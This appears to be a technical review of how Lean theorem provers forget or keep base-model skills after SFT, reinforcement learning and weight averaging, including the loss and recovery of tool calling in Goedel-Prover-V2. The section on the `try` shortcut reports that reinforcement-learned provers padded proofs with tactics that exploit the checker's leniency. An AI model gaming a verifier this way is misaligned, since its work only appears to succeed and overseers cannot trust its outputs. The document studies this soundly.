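In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics questions, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no drift penalty. They then tested the models on six other benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a test of instruction following.

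Both GRPO and SFT improved the models at the new task, but only SFT substantially lowered their scores on the other benchmarks. Those scores fell most when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop elsewhere. The pattern also appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers turned to a much smaller network that they could train to completion many times. It had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. They measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on the new task,

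KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)),

where the sum runs over possible answers y and the result is averaged over prompts x. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever algorithm they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the same divergence explained 71%.

Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model writes valid proof A of some theorem 6% of the time, valid proof B 2% of the time, and an invalid proof otherwise. The smallest change that makes it always succeed keeps the 3:1 ratio, so that it writes A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence of the new model from the old one is then ln(1/0.08), or 2.5. The divergence is 3.9 if SFT teaches the model to write only B, and 9.2 if SFT teaches it to write only a proof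 C that it would have written once in 10,000 attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the closest model that always succeeds. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network.

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the result: it trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task by testing an algorithm that reinforces the model's own correct answers and ignores its mistakes. It preserved other abilities about as well as GRPO. Training on other models' correct and incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. They conclude that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers,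 rather than from learning from mistakes, as Lai and colleagues had suggested.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion and also tested how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. A model forgot severely when fine-tuned only on answers it had generated before training began. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to reduce forgetting. Fine-tuning on answers from a reinforcement learning run also reduced it.

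These results make expert iteration look safer than SFT on another model's proofs, but only if the model trains on its own recent attempts. The first Goedel-Prover doesn't quite meet this condition, because each round restarted from the base model and trained it on proofs by a later prover. The first SFT round of Goedel-Prover-V2 is even further from meeting it, because the Qwen models learned from proofs by DeepSeek's provers. Many of those proofs were probably closer to C than to A in the example above. The third round fits the condition better, since most of its proofs presumably came from the model that then trained on them.

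Shenfeld and colleagues did not include formal proof among their tasks, and no study of Lean training seems to have made the same comparison. They also applied reinforcement learning directly to chat models, whereas a prover has usually first been through SFT on a very large number of proofs. If reinforcement learning keeps a prover close to its starting point, it preserves the losses from SFT along with the remaining abilities. The experiments therefore suggest that reinforcement learning adds little further forgetting, but they don't suggest that a prover trained this way has retained much of its base model.

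### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, offer a different reason to expect little forgetting. They found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights across ten models and seven algorithms, including GRPO. The changes were spread thinly over almost the whole network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 70% to 95% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 5% to 15% after SFT. Its examples include 7B DeepSeekMath models, which are closely related to the older DeepSeek provers but were trained for informal mathematics.

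Shenfeld and colleagues think these weights stayed the same mostly because of rounding. Developers often store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Around 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight leaves it unchanged. When the researchers repeated the training with more precise numbers, nearly all the weights changed, but the models performed identically.

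This objection seems strong to me as far as the mechanism goes. Tiny updates are still a sign of gentle training, even if rounding hides them. But the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the small network, so a count of unchanged weights is weak evidence of what a prover remembers.

### The `try` shortcut

Reinforcement learning can also make a prover narrower within Lean. Lin and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the first Goedel-Prover, using GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO).

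| Training | Pass@32 | Pass@3200 | Average proof length | Average uses of `try` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.50 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.16 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.89 |
| DPO that favors short proofs | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.11 |

In Lean, `try` runs a tactic and carries on whether or not it works, so adding `try norm_num` to a proof rarely makes it fail and occasionally closes a goal. Lean doesn't check for elegance, so a model that scatters such lines through its proofs benefits slightly, with almost no penalty. The main drawback is longer checking time. Lin and colleagues got better results when they treated a proof that timed out as a failure than when they gave it a neutral reward, and far fewer proofs then timed out.

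They regard the overuse of `try` as overfitting to a shortcut. Favoring short proofs in DPO got rid of it, but the model still gained little at pass@3200, so it can't be the only reason for the poor result with many attempts.

A likelier reason is that training raises the average success rate, while pass@k requires only one success per problem. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 1%. With 32 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 28% chance of solving the second. If training changes the rates to 90% and 0.1%, the average reward rises from 0.255 to 0.45, but the chance of solving the second problem falls to 3%. In the GRPO experiment, the average reward rose throughout training, but the pass@16 score stopped improving after about 20 steps.

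A prover that concentrates on its most reliable methods may retain the others but use them too rarely for them to appear in a few dozen attempts. Chung and colleagues suspect that this kind of narrowing also affected Goedel-Prover-V2.

### Averaging with earlier weights

Lin and colleagues saw the same loss of variety while developing Goedel-Prover-V2. Late in both SFT and reinforcement learning, pass@1 went up while pass@32 went down. They responded by averaging the weights of the trained model, θ, with those of a base model, θ₀:

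(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

If a weight is 0.30 in the base model and 0.40 in the trained one, and α is 0.8, the new weight is 0.38. Every weight is averaged the same way, with no further training. The two models must have the same architecture, and in practice averaging usually fails unless one model was made by further training the other.

They averaged the trained model with the base model after the second round of SFT, after the third round, and after reinforcement learning. The last averaging produced the released prover.

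For the first averaging, θ₀ is almost certainly Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B, since SFT began with those models. It is less clear what θ₀ is in the later averagings. Lin and colleagues keep using the phrase "base model", which suggests Qwen3 throughout, but it could also mean the model that each stage started from. In that case, the final averaging mixed the prover with the version from just before reinforcement learning, and that version was already a strong prover.

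They don't give the value of α for the released models either. They tested 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on checkpoints from three points in reinforcement learning. Their description of the test calls α the weight of the base model, but in their formula, and again a few lines after the description, a lower α means more of the base model, so α is probably the weight of the trained model. A larger share of the base model lowered pass@1. Pass@32 was best at an intermediate mixture, and the benefit was greater when the prover could correct its own mistakes.

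The choice of θ₀ considerably affects how much of the Lean training remains in the final weights. Each averaging multiplies the distance between the trained model and θ₀ by α. The change from the first two SFT rounds is therefore scaled down three times if θ₀ is always Qwen3, but only once if θ₀ is the model at the start of each stage. The table shows the share of each change that remains, using α = 0.8 every time as an illustration.

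| Change made by | θ₀ is always Qwen3 | θ₀ is the start of each stage |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds of SFT | α³ = 51% | α = 80% |
| Third round of SFT | α² = 64% | α = 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | α = 80% | α = 80% |

With α = 0.6, the first row would be 22% and 60%. On either reading, averaging moved the prover back toward Qwen3 at least once, though later training may have reversed some of this. The released weights alone aren't enough to determine which reading is correct, because calculating α would also require the weights from just before the final averaging.

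Averaging with the base model complicates comparisons between checkpoints. The final Goedel-Prover-V2 calls tools somewhat more often than the SFT version, and Chung and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the two differ. Reinforcement learning may have caused the increase, but averaging with Qwen3, which calls tools well, could also have caused it. Testing the prover immediately before and after its final averaging would separate the two explanations.

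Lin and colleagues chose their mixtures for theorem-proving performance and report no tests of general knowledge or conversation. A model with a 20% share of Qwen3's weights doesn't necessarily have 20% of its abilities, because a network's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights. An ability may stay absent over a wide range of mixtures and then return quickly. When Chung and colleagues mixed much larger shares of Qwen3 into the SFT version, tool calls came back, but the prover got worse at Lean.

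## The loss and recovery of tool use in Goedel-Prover-V2

In April 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2 had lost nearly all of its base model's ability to call tools, and that fine-tuning on 100 examples restored much of it. They tested one version of the prover from before reinforcement learning and one from after. All five researchers had also helped build the prover. Their experiment is the most direct one on retention in a Lean prover, although tool calling has little to do with mathematics.

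### Tool calls before and after Lean training

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models write tool calls with the right function name and arguments. A typical question describes one or more functions, for example for weather forecasts or file operations, and adds a user's request. The grading works on the syntax tree of each call, so it can check a call without running anything (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

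Some questions in the "non-live" part of the benchmark require one call to the only function provided. Others require the model to choose among functions, make several calls at once, or do both. The "live" part contains similar questions about user-contributed functions.

Qwen3-32B, the base model, scored 89.44% on the non-live questions. The prover scored 4.56% after SFT and 18.13% after reinforcement learning. The base model's figure looks sound, since LLM Reference's *BFCL* lists an official result of 88.77% for the same model.

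These scores alone don't show whether the prover wrote wrong calls or no calls. Another set of questions offers only functions that are useless for the request, so the correct response is to call nothing. The SFT prover got 95.83% of these right, compared with 80.00% for Qwen3-32B. A model that never calls a tool would score 100%, so the prover's high score isn't a sign of good judgment, but it does suggest that the prover failed the ordinary questions mostly by not producing a valid call rather than by choosing the wrong function.

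### How the researchers made the traces

Chung and colleagues wanted to restore tool use using only examples from Lean. Each example had to show a model searching Mathlib for a lemma and then using it in a valid proof. The search tool, LeanSearch, takes a query in English or Lean and returns theorems with a similar meaning. Qwen3-32B searched competently, but fewer than 1 in 200 of its proofs compiled. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote much better proofs but didn't search, so neither model could produce good examples alone.

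The researchers therefore combined the two. They started with roughly 250,000 problems in Lean and had Qwen3-32B reason, search and write a proof for each. They discarded that proof, gave the rest of the text to the prover and had it write a new proof. This raised the share of proofs that compiled to 21%. They kept a trace only if its new proof compiled and used at least one theorem from the search results, which left about 18,000 traces.

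One of the traces proves that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every positive whole number n. The reasoning finds that

3(14n + 3) = 2(21n + 4) + 1,

since both sides equal 42n + 9. Any common divisor of the numerator and denominator must therefore divide 1. The model then searches for a lemma that turns an equation of this form into a statement about the greatest common divisor. It finds one in the results and needs only two lines of Lean to finish.

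The researchers selected the 100 traces by set criteria rather than sampling them at random. They favored traces with several searches, varied queries and proofs that used more of the retrieved theorems. They also balanced the number of searches and limited how many traces came from any one part of Mathlib. Their main result therefore applies to 100 carefully chosen traces, and an arbitrary 100 might be less effective.

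They fine-tuned each version of the prover separately on 100, 1,000 and 18,000 traces. To keep the total amount of training roughly comparable, they made 128 passes over the smallest set, 32 over the middle one and one over the largest.

### What came back

The table gives the BFCL scores. The multi-turn column is the average of four tests in which the user makes several requests in one conversation.

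| Model | Non-live | Live | Correctly calls nothing | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.44% | 81.87% | 80.00% | 46.4% |
| Prover after SFT | 4.56% | 6.14% | 95.83% | 0.0% |
| … with 100 traces | 83.83% | 72.91% | 21.67% | 8.1% |
| … with 1,000 traces | 83.50% | 72.91% | 36.25% | 12.3% |
| … with 18,000 traces | 80.21% | 70.32% | 49.17% | 4.5% |
| Prover after reinforcement learning | 18.13% | 18.73% | 91.25% | 0.1% |
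| … with 100 traces | 85.81% | 69.20% | 21.67% | 12.1% |
| … with 1,000 traces | 85.71% | 74.91% | 33.75% | 13.5% |
| … with 18,000 traces | 83.88% | 73.64% | 34.58% | 5.6% |

After training on 100 traces, the SFT prover reached 94% of its base model's non-live score. The traces use only one tool, which takes one argument, the search query, so the prover can't have learned from them how to choose between functions. Yet its score on the non-live questions that require several calls and a choice of functions rose from 1.5% to 81.5%.

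The prover also started calling tools when it shouldn't. The benchmark has 240 questions where the correct response is to call no tool, according to *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for EvalScope, which is software that runs the test. Qwen3-32B correctly called no tool on 192 of them, but the prover trained on 100 traces was correct on only 52. Chung and colleagues think it learned to call a tool whenever one is available, because the traces contain no cases where searching would be wrong.

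That can't be the whole explanation, because the prover improved when it trained on more of the same kind of trace. It got 49% of these questions right with 18,000 traces and 67% with 120,000, though the researchers list the 120,000-trace run without describing it. Repetition may be part of the explanation, since training 128 times on the same 100 successful searches could create a stronger habit than one pass over 18,000 different ones. The larger set may also have included a few traces without a search, since the researchers removed such traces when they selected the smaller sets.

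The prover recovered much less of its ability to handle longer conversations. In the basic multi-turn test, Qwen3-32B scored 63.5% and the SFT prover scored zero. Training the prover on 100 traces raised its score to only 17.5%. The score reached 27.5% with 1,000 traces but fell to 9.5% with 18,000 and 2% with 120,000. Recovery was similarly poor on the three memory-tool tests, where Qwen3-32B averaged 26% and the prover trained on 100 traces averaged 3%.

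These weaknesses qualify the claim that tool use largely came back. According to LLM Reference, multi-turn questions count for 30% of the benchmark's official overall score, and web search and memory for another 40%. The non-live and live questions, on which the prover recovered well, together count for 20%. The prover mainly regained the ability to turn one clear request into correct calls.

### Lemma search and Lean scores

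The researchers also tested whether the restored searches helped with proofs. In these pass@32 scores, Qwen3-32B and the retrained provers had search, and the original provers did not.

| Model | ProofNet | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.44% | 14.34% |
| Prover after SFT | 21.51% | 84.02% |
| … with 100 traces | 25.81% | 81.97% |
| … with 1,000 traces | 27.96% | 82.79% |
| … with 18,000 traces | 27.96% | 85.25% |
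| Prover after reinforcement learning | 22.58% | 87.70% |
| … with 100 traces | 26.88% | 83.20% |
| … with 1,000 traces | 26.88% | 84.43% |
| … with 18,000 traces | 26.88% | 84.02% |

After fine-tuning on 100 traces, the SFT prover solved 48 ProofNet problems, up from 40, and 200 miniF2F problems, down from 205. The loss on miniF2F is small enough to be chance. The reinforcement-learned version solved 11 fewer miniF2F problems with 100 traces and 9 fewer even with 18,000. The extra fine-tuning may have removed some of what reinforcement learning had added.

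Searching is more useful on ProofNet because its problems often depend on a specific Mathlib result. After training on the traces, the SFT prover searched in more than 99% of its attempts. With 100 traces, it solved 48 ProofNet problems, 45 of which had a proof that used a retrieved theorem.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, however, because the retrained prover also had extra fine-tuning and could reason again after seeing the results. Pasting the same search results into the original prover's prompt would show how much of the gain depends on restoring tool calls. *OProver* (2026) describes a 32B prover that works roughly this way. Its software looks up similar verified proofs and adds them to the prompt, together with Lean's response to the previous attempt. The prover reaches 33.2% on ProofNet at pass@32. Because it was trained differently and on far more data,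 this result doesn't confirm the gain that Chung and colleagues found, but it shows that a prover can use retrieved material without writing a tool call.

### Theorem names the prover never wrote unaided

Chung and colleagues wanted to know whether search supplies theorem names the prover couldn't have produced or only prompts it to use names it could already produce. They collected every theorem name that the SFT prover wrote in its ProofNet attempts without search, including failed attempts, and called this set the model's generative support.

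The successful proofs from the prover with 100 traces used retrieved theorems 790 times. In 359 of these uses (45%), the name was outside the set. These 359 uses involved 63 different theorems, most of them specialized, such as the solvability of quotient groups. The names inside the set were mostly basic ones like `mul_assoc`, the associative law for multiplication. Of the 48 solved problems, 36 had a proof with at least one name from outside the set. The proportion of outside names was 50% with 1,000 traces and 48% with 18,000.

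A name can be missing from this set even though the prover is able to write it. If only one problem calls for a certain lemma, and the prover has a 5% chance of naming it in each attempt, the chance that it never does so in 32 attempts is 0.95³², or about 19%. The set also covers only names that came up while the prover worked on ProofNet, since nobody asked it directly what a theorem is called in Mathlib.

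A prover can also have learned a theorem without having learned its Lean name. In one published trace, the retrained prover has to show that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. It identifies this as a generalization of Wilson's theorem before it searches, and the search then returns the Lean name, `FiniteField.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`.

The use of an unfamiliar theorem also does not show that the proof needed it. The prover had already solved 40 problems without search. If it could still solve all of those, only 8 of the 48 were new, so it had already solved at least 28 of the 36 problems with an outside name without search.

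In another published trace, the prover searches for a theorem it doesn't need. A function f is never negative, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and the task is to show that one of its derivatives is zero somewhere. The prover searches for the theorem that the derivative is zero at a local minimum, a name outside its set, and applies it at 0. But the Lean statement also allows the zeroth derivative, which is f itself, so the assumption f(0) = 0 is enough to prove it.

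The count also doesn't show what Lean training removed, because the researchers didn't collect the names that Qwen3-32B writes unaided. The base model may never have known the 63 missing names. The count does support the narrower claim that the prover regularly uses search results that it rarely or never produces from memory.

### Mixing the prover with its base model

Before making any traces, Chung and colleagues tried to restore tool use by interpolating between the weights of the SFT prover and those of Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%. They used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of the straight line of ordinary weight averaging. The difference between the two methods is probably small for a model and its own base.

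They told each mixture to use the search tool on Lean problems, and counted the problems where at least one attempt contained a valid call. This measure is lenient, since a model that rarely searches can still score well. As the share of Qwen3-32B grew, the mixtures searched more but proved fewer theorems, on both miniF2F and ProofNet. No mixture was good at both searching and proving, whereas fine-tuning on traces restored searching with little loss in theorems proved.

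Some mixtures wrote about tools without making a valid call. The researchers treat this as a sign that the prover still had some awareness of tools, but that awareness could have come from the Qwen3-32B weights in every mixture. The return of tool calls is just as ambiguous, because mixing in a model that can call tools should help whether the prover's own ability was suppressed or erased.

### Suppressed or relearned

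Chung and colleagues conclude that Lean training suppressed tool use without destroying it. Besides the sweep, their evidence is that 100 traces worked about as well as 18,000 and that training in one call format improved performance in another. They argue that if Lean training had erased the ability, recovery should have grown in proportion to the data and shouldn't have carried over to a new format.

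The evidence about formats is weaker than it looks. The researchers contrast XML-style calls in the traces with JSON calls in BFCL, but their appendix shows that each call in the traces is a JSON object inside a pair of XML tags. Qwen's *Key Concepts* shows that Qwen3's standard tool-calling template gives almost exactly the same instructions as the appendix. So the traces taught the prover its base model's original format. BFCL can test a model through its native format or an ordinary prompt, and the researchers don't specify which they used. If they used the native format, the training and test formats were probably much the same.

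The small number of traces is also less decisive than it sounds. The researchers used a batch size of 256, so 128 passes over 100 traces amount to

100 × 128 / 256 = 50 updates,

assuming full batches. The same calculation gives 125 updates for 1,000 traces and about 70 for 18,000. The comparison therefore varies how many different traces the prover sees much more than how long it trains. Recovery that levels off at 100 traces could mean that the ability was dormant. It could also mean that the format is easy to learn and 50 updates are enough to learn it.

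The study's results can't distinguish between these, because it has no control model that never had the skill. The raw Qwen3 models could serve as controls, since Qwen describes them as not knowing the chat template. An experimenter could give the raw and finished 8B models the same Lean training and then the same 100 traces. If the finished model recovered much faster, its earlier tool training would probably be the reason. The control would be imperfect, because the raw models may have learned something about tool calls from pretraining text.

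Qwen3-32B, the base model, wrote all the searches in the traces, so the prover learned from samples of the lost behavior written by a model that still had it. These samples may pull the prover's weights back toward the base model more effectively than equally good text from another source. The researchers mention OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as another capable tool user, and traces with its searches would have made a useful comparison.

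The best evidence that the prover retained some of its earlier ability is the range of questions that improved. Training on one search tool can't explain how it learned to pick the right function out of several and fill in its arguments. It must have kept whatever it needs for that through training on 1.79 million Lean examples. This could be the old skill of calling tools, or something more general, such as the ability to read a function's description and write code that matches it. If it was the more general ability, the prover relearned the habit of calling tools but already had most of what the habit requires.

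A test without retraining would avoid this dispute. One could give the SFT prover a BFCL question and the opening of a tool call, and see whether it completes the call correctly.

The prover's poor judgment about when not to call a tool doesn't prove that this ability was erased. Training on the traces rewarded a search every time, which could have hidden whatever judgment remained. A few dozen examples in which the model rightly answers without a tool would be an easy way to test this. The multi-turn scores fell again with the largest sets of traces, and there is no good explanation for that yet.

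### Why the final prover called more tools

Before any training on traces, the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.13% on non-live questions, four times the SFT version's score. Most of the improvement was on easy questions. It scored 46.5% on simple Python functions, compared with 10.75% for the SFT version, but only 3.5% on questions that need several calls and a choice of functions.

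Reinforcement learning didn't reward tool calls, though practice in responding to Lean's error messages might have helped restore them indirectly. Averaging with earlier weights is a more obvious explanation for their return. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 87.7% on miniF2F, within the 88.1% ± 0.8% that Lin and colleagues report for the released prover, so the two are probably the same model. If so, it had gone through the final averaging, and in the interpolation sweep a larger share of Qwen3-32B did bring back tool calls.

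It is unclear, though, whether the final averaging used Qwen3-32B or the model from the start of reinforcement learning. If it used the starting model, and that model was also the SFT version in the study, averaging couldn't have added anything from Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning would have to explain the higher score. Averaging still seems the more likely cause.

### Replications

The study by Chung and colleagues is listed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but no replication or published reply seems to have appeared. The BFCL results come from two versions of one prover at one size, with apparently one training run per set of traces. The 8B Goedel-Prover-V2 would be the cheapest model to start a replication with. Testing DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B would also be informative, because its base model had no particular training in tool use. If the same 100 traces worked equally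 well on that model, rapid recovery would be much weaker evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2 had kept the skill.

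## Natural language and informal mathematics after formal training

Lean training removed nearly all tool calls from Goedel-Prover-V2, but the prover still reasons at length in English before it writes a proof, as do most other recent provers that write whole proofs. These provers have therefore kept some command of natural language. Their reasoning doesn't show how well they would answer mathematics questions that don't involve Lean or follow instructions unlike those in their training, and developers rarely test either ability.

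### A proof plan in English

Ren and colleagues reproduce a complete answer from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, changing only how the formulas are typeset. The integers p, q and r satisfy 1 < p < q < r, and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The task is to show that (p, q, r) is either (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15).

The prover starts by writing the divisibility condition as an equation with a whole number k:

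pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1).

It argues that k is less than pqr/((p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)), which is at most 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 = 4, so k must be 1, 2 or 3. It rules out k = 1 and finds (3, 5, 15) for k = 2. For k = 3 and p = 2, it loses the term −3qr while substituting, gets an equation with no solutions and concludes that this case is empty. Then it writes: "Wait, but we need to revisit the case when p = 2." It goes back to

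2qr − 1 = 3(q − 1)(r − 1),

rearranges this correctly into (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5 and finds q = 4 and r = 8.

Other mistakes remain, such as when the prover writes, for k = 3 and p = 3, that (3q − 6)(4r − 8) equals −47 instead of 20. Its conclusion that there is no solution still holds, because the left side is at least 72. Training barely penalizes slips like this, since the reward depends mainly on whether Lean accepts the proof that follows.

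The passage shows that the prover can write coherent mathematical English, do algebra in ordinary notation and go back to a step that went wrong. It is weaker evidence that the prover could solve the problem from scratch, because the statement gives both solutions and a prover that has found only one can detect that the other is missing.

The reasoning text was also a training target, and the first examples came from the DeepSeek-V3 chat model. The layout of the plan, and perhaps even the "Wait", may therefore come from Lean training rather than from the base model. The large prover's English grammar and vocabulary were almost certainly retained from pretraining, because its fine-tuning data had only hundreds of examples with reasoning, far too few to teach a model a language.

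The provers also solve more problems when they write out their reasoning first. On miniF2F at pass@32, the large prover's score rises from 73.8% when asked for code alone to 82.4% when asked to reason first, and the small one's rises from 68.0% to 75.6%. But reasoning makes the answers nine or ten times longer, and the final reinforcement learning stage targeted the reasoning mode, so some of the gain may come from extra computation or training rather than from the use of English.

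Even when the prompt asks only for code, the large prover often adds short English comments to its proofs. Ren and colleagues think these resemble implicit reasoning steps. Their printed example, a proof that cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2, supports this only in part. A comment about using the triple angle identity comes just before the prover applies it. But a comment about using "the quadratic equation" comes before a line that proves only that cos(π/7) equals itself, and the next equation in the proof is a cubic. The comments are fluent, but a reader couldn't rely on them to understand the proof.

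As Lean training continues, it can give a prover more practice at reasoning in words. In *Spark-Prover-X1*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe a 7B prover whose average answer grew from 2,887 to 5,122 tokens over successive rounds of expert iteration, which they attribute to longer chains of thought. Provers that write only Lean get no such practice, and we can learn almost nothing about their English from their normal output.

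### Reading problems in English

Many prompts contain an English version of the problem, but a valid proof doesn't show that the prover read it. In a prompt that Ji and colleagues print for Leanabell-Prover-V2, the English part asks for the value of

11⁵ − 5 × 11⁴ + 10 × 11³ − 10 × 11² + 5 × 11 − 1

and gives the answer, 100,000. The Lean statement below it contains the same equation, so the prover could ignore the English and still succeed. To find out whether a prover uses the English, an experimenter could pair each Lean statement with the English text of a different problem. If the success rate stayed the same, the prover was probably ignoring the text.

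Autoformalization is a better test, because the model has only the English to work from. Zhou and colleagues trained a translation model, Spark-Formalizer-X1-7B, alongside their prover. In each round, they fine-tuned the two models separately from the same checkpoint, which had already had further pretraining on formal and informal mathematics. The table shows how often at least one of eight translations was both accepted by Lean as well formed and judged by another language model to match the original. Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B is a similar translation model from the Goedel-Prover-V2 developers.

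| Source of the problems | Spark-Formalizer-X1-7B | Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| ProofNet | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| Theorems from textbooks | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| College-level problems | 30.2% | 27.2% |

A model can thus go through a lot of formal training and still read competition problems well enough to translate them. Results are much worse for advanced material, perhaps because the Lean definitions are harder to find rather than because the English is harder to read. The language model that does the second check can also make mistakes.

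These scores come from models trained specifically to translate, so they are only indirect evidence about provers. Spark-Prover-X1 starts from the same pretrained model as its formalizer but was fine-tuned on proofs. Testing it on the same English problems would show how much of the ability to translate them survives that fine-tuning.

Some provers also train on longer English texts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system whose Lean prover can take a proof in ordinary language as part of its prompt. Some of its reinforcement learning tasks supplied an informal proof sketch, and others supplied a summary of earlier failed attempts. When the prover runs out of room for an attempt, it can write such a summary and start again from it. This training exercises fairly general language skills, reading a proof and summarizing one's own work, only on mathematics.

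### Using premises in the prompt

A related ability is using information in the prompt. TheoremBench tests this by comparing provers with and without earlier results as premises. In one example from Pham and colleagues, the task is to show that the number of certain subgroups of a group divides another number. The added premise gives a formula for how many of these subgroups there are, which is a useful step towards the proof.

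| Prover | Without premises | With premises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The benchmark has 83 groups of theorems, but these percentages are consistent only with a comparison over 57 of them. If the comparison did use 57, DeepSeek's prover proved 12 more theorems with the premises, the newer Goedel-Prover four more, and Kimina's prover one more. Kimina's gain could easily be chance.

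The provers in the first and last rows both descend from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, so their shared pretraining can't explain why one gained so much from the premises and the other gained nothing. DeepSeek's prover was later extended to handle longer texts, trained on reasoning from a much larger prover, and trained with reinforcement learning. The first Goedel-Prover was trained only with SFT on proofs without reasoning. Perhaps a prover needs to reason before it writes to use an unfamiliar premise, but the two differ in too many ways to be sure.

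The comparison also doesn't show whether DeepSeek's later training added the skill or Goedel-Prover's fine-tuning suppressed it. Testing the shared base model on the same theorems would help distinguish these explanations. That would still be a test of reading Lean, since the premises are Lean assumptions. Stating the premises in English instead would test whether a prover can understand a result in ordinary language and use it in a formal proof.

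### Missing scores on ordinary tests

Standard tests exist for the other abilities. MATH and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, measure informal problem solving. IFEval measures instruction-following with requests that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. General conversation is harder to score, so researchers often have people or another model compare two answers.

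The published evaluations of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Leanabell-Prover-V2, Spark-Prover-X1 and Seed-Prover 1.5 concentrate on formal proofs, though Spark's also tests its formalizer on translation into Lean. None of them compares the provers with their base models on these ordinary tests. Some include AIME problems, but as Lean statements to prove. When Ji and colleagues report that their provers solved one or two of 15 AIME problems, they are counting formal proofs rather than answers.

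Zhou and colleagues write that their further pretraining improved the model's formal mathematics while retaining its understanding of natural language. Their data makes this plausible, since it included informal problems and proofs, translation in both directions and more than 100 differently worded prompts for each type of data. But they report results for the finished prover only on Lean proofs, so the claim remains untested outside formal mathematics.

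Anyone who runs these tests on a prover and its base model should also record how often the prover replies with Lean when the question calls for a number. Suppose it answers 60% of the questions with Lean and gets three-quarters of the rest right. Its overall score is

0.4 × 0.75 = 30%,

even though it solves most of the problems that it actually tries to answer. Scores of 30% and 75% would lead to very different conclusions about its informal mathematics. The higher figure could mislead too, if the prover tends to answer in English only when the question is easy. Starting every answer with a few words of English would reduce this problem.

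Tests of instruction-following should likewise use instructions that were not part of the prover's training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a plan before the proof when prompted to, and Leanabell-Prover-V2 puts its code between the markers that its prompt specifies, but both were trained on these instructions. A better test would ask for something new but compatible with proving, such as a plan in exactly four sentences or a summary in French. This would test whether the prover still follows instructions without also requiring it to recognize a completely different task.

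### The AIME comparison

Ren and colleagues tested models on 15 number theory and algebra problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, leaving out geometry, combinatorics and counting problems because these are awkward to state in Lean. DeepSeek-V3 solved eight of them informally, and the large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved six in Lean. This comparison does not test retention, because it did not measure how well the prover solves problems informally.

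| | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The question | A Lean statement that includes the correct answer |
| Task | Find the answer | Prove that the answer is correct |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 512 |
| Counts as solved if | The most common answer is correct | Lean accepts at least one proof |
| Solved | 8 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The two models had different tasks, so their results don't show that Lean training made the model solve two fewer problems. Neither task is always easier. Having the answer helps when finding it is the main difficulty, but a correct answer guessed from a pattern gets full credit on AIME, whereas Lean requires a proof that covers every case.

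The scoring rules differ just as much. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. A majority vote will usually pick the wrong answer, but at least one of 16 independent attempts will be right with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The prover needed only one success and had many more attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, it proved four of the 15.

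The models aren't before-and-after versions of each other either. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a chat model, while the prover was trained from the raw DeepSeek-V3-Base.

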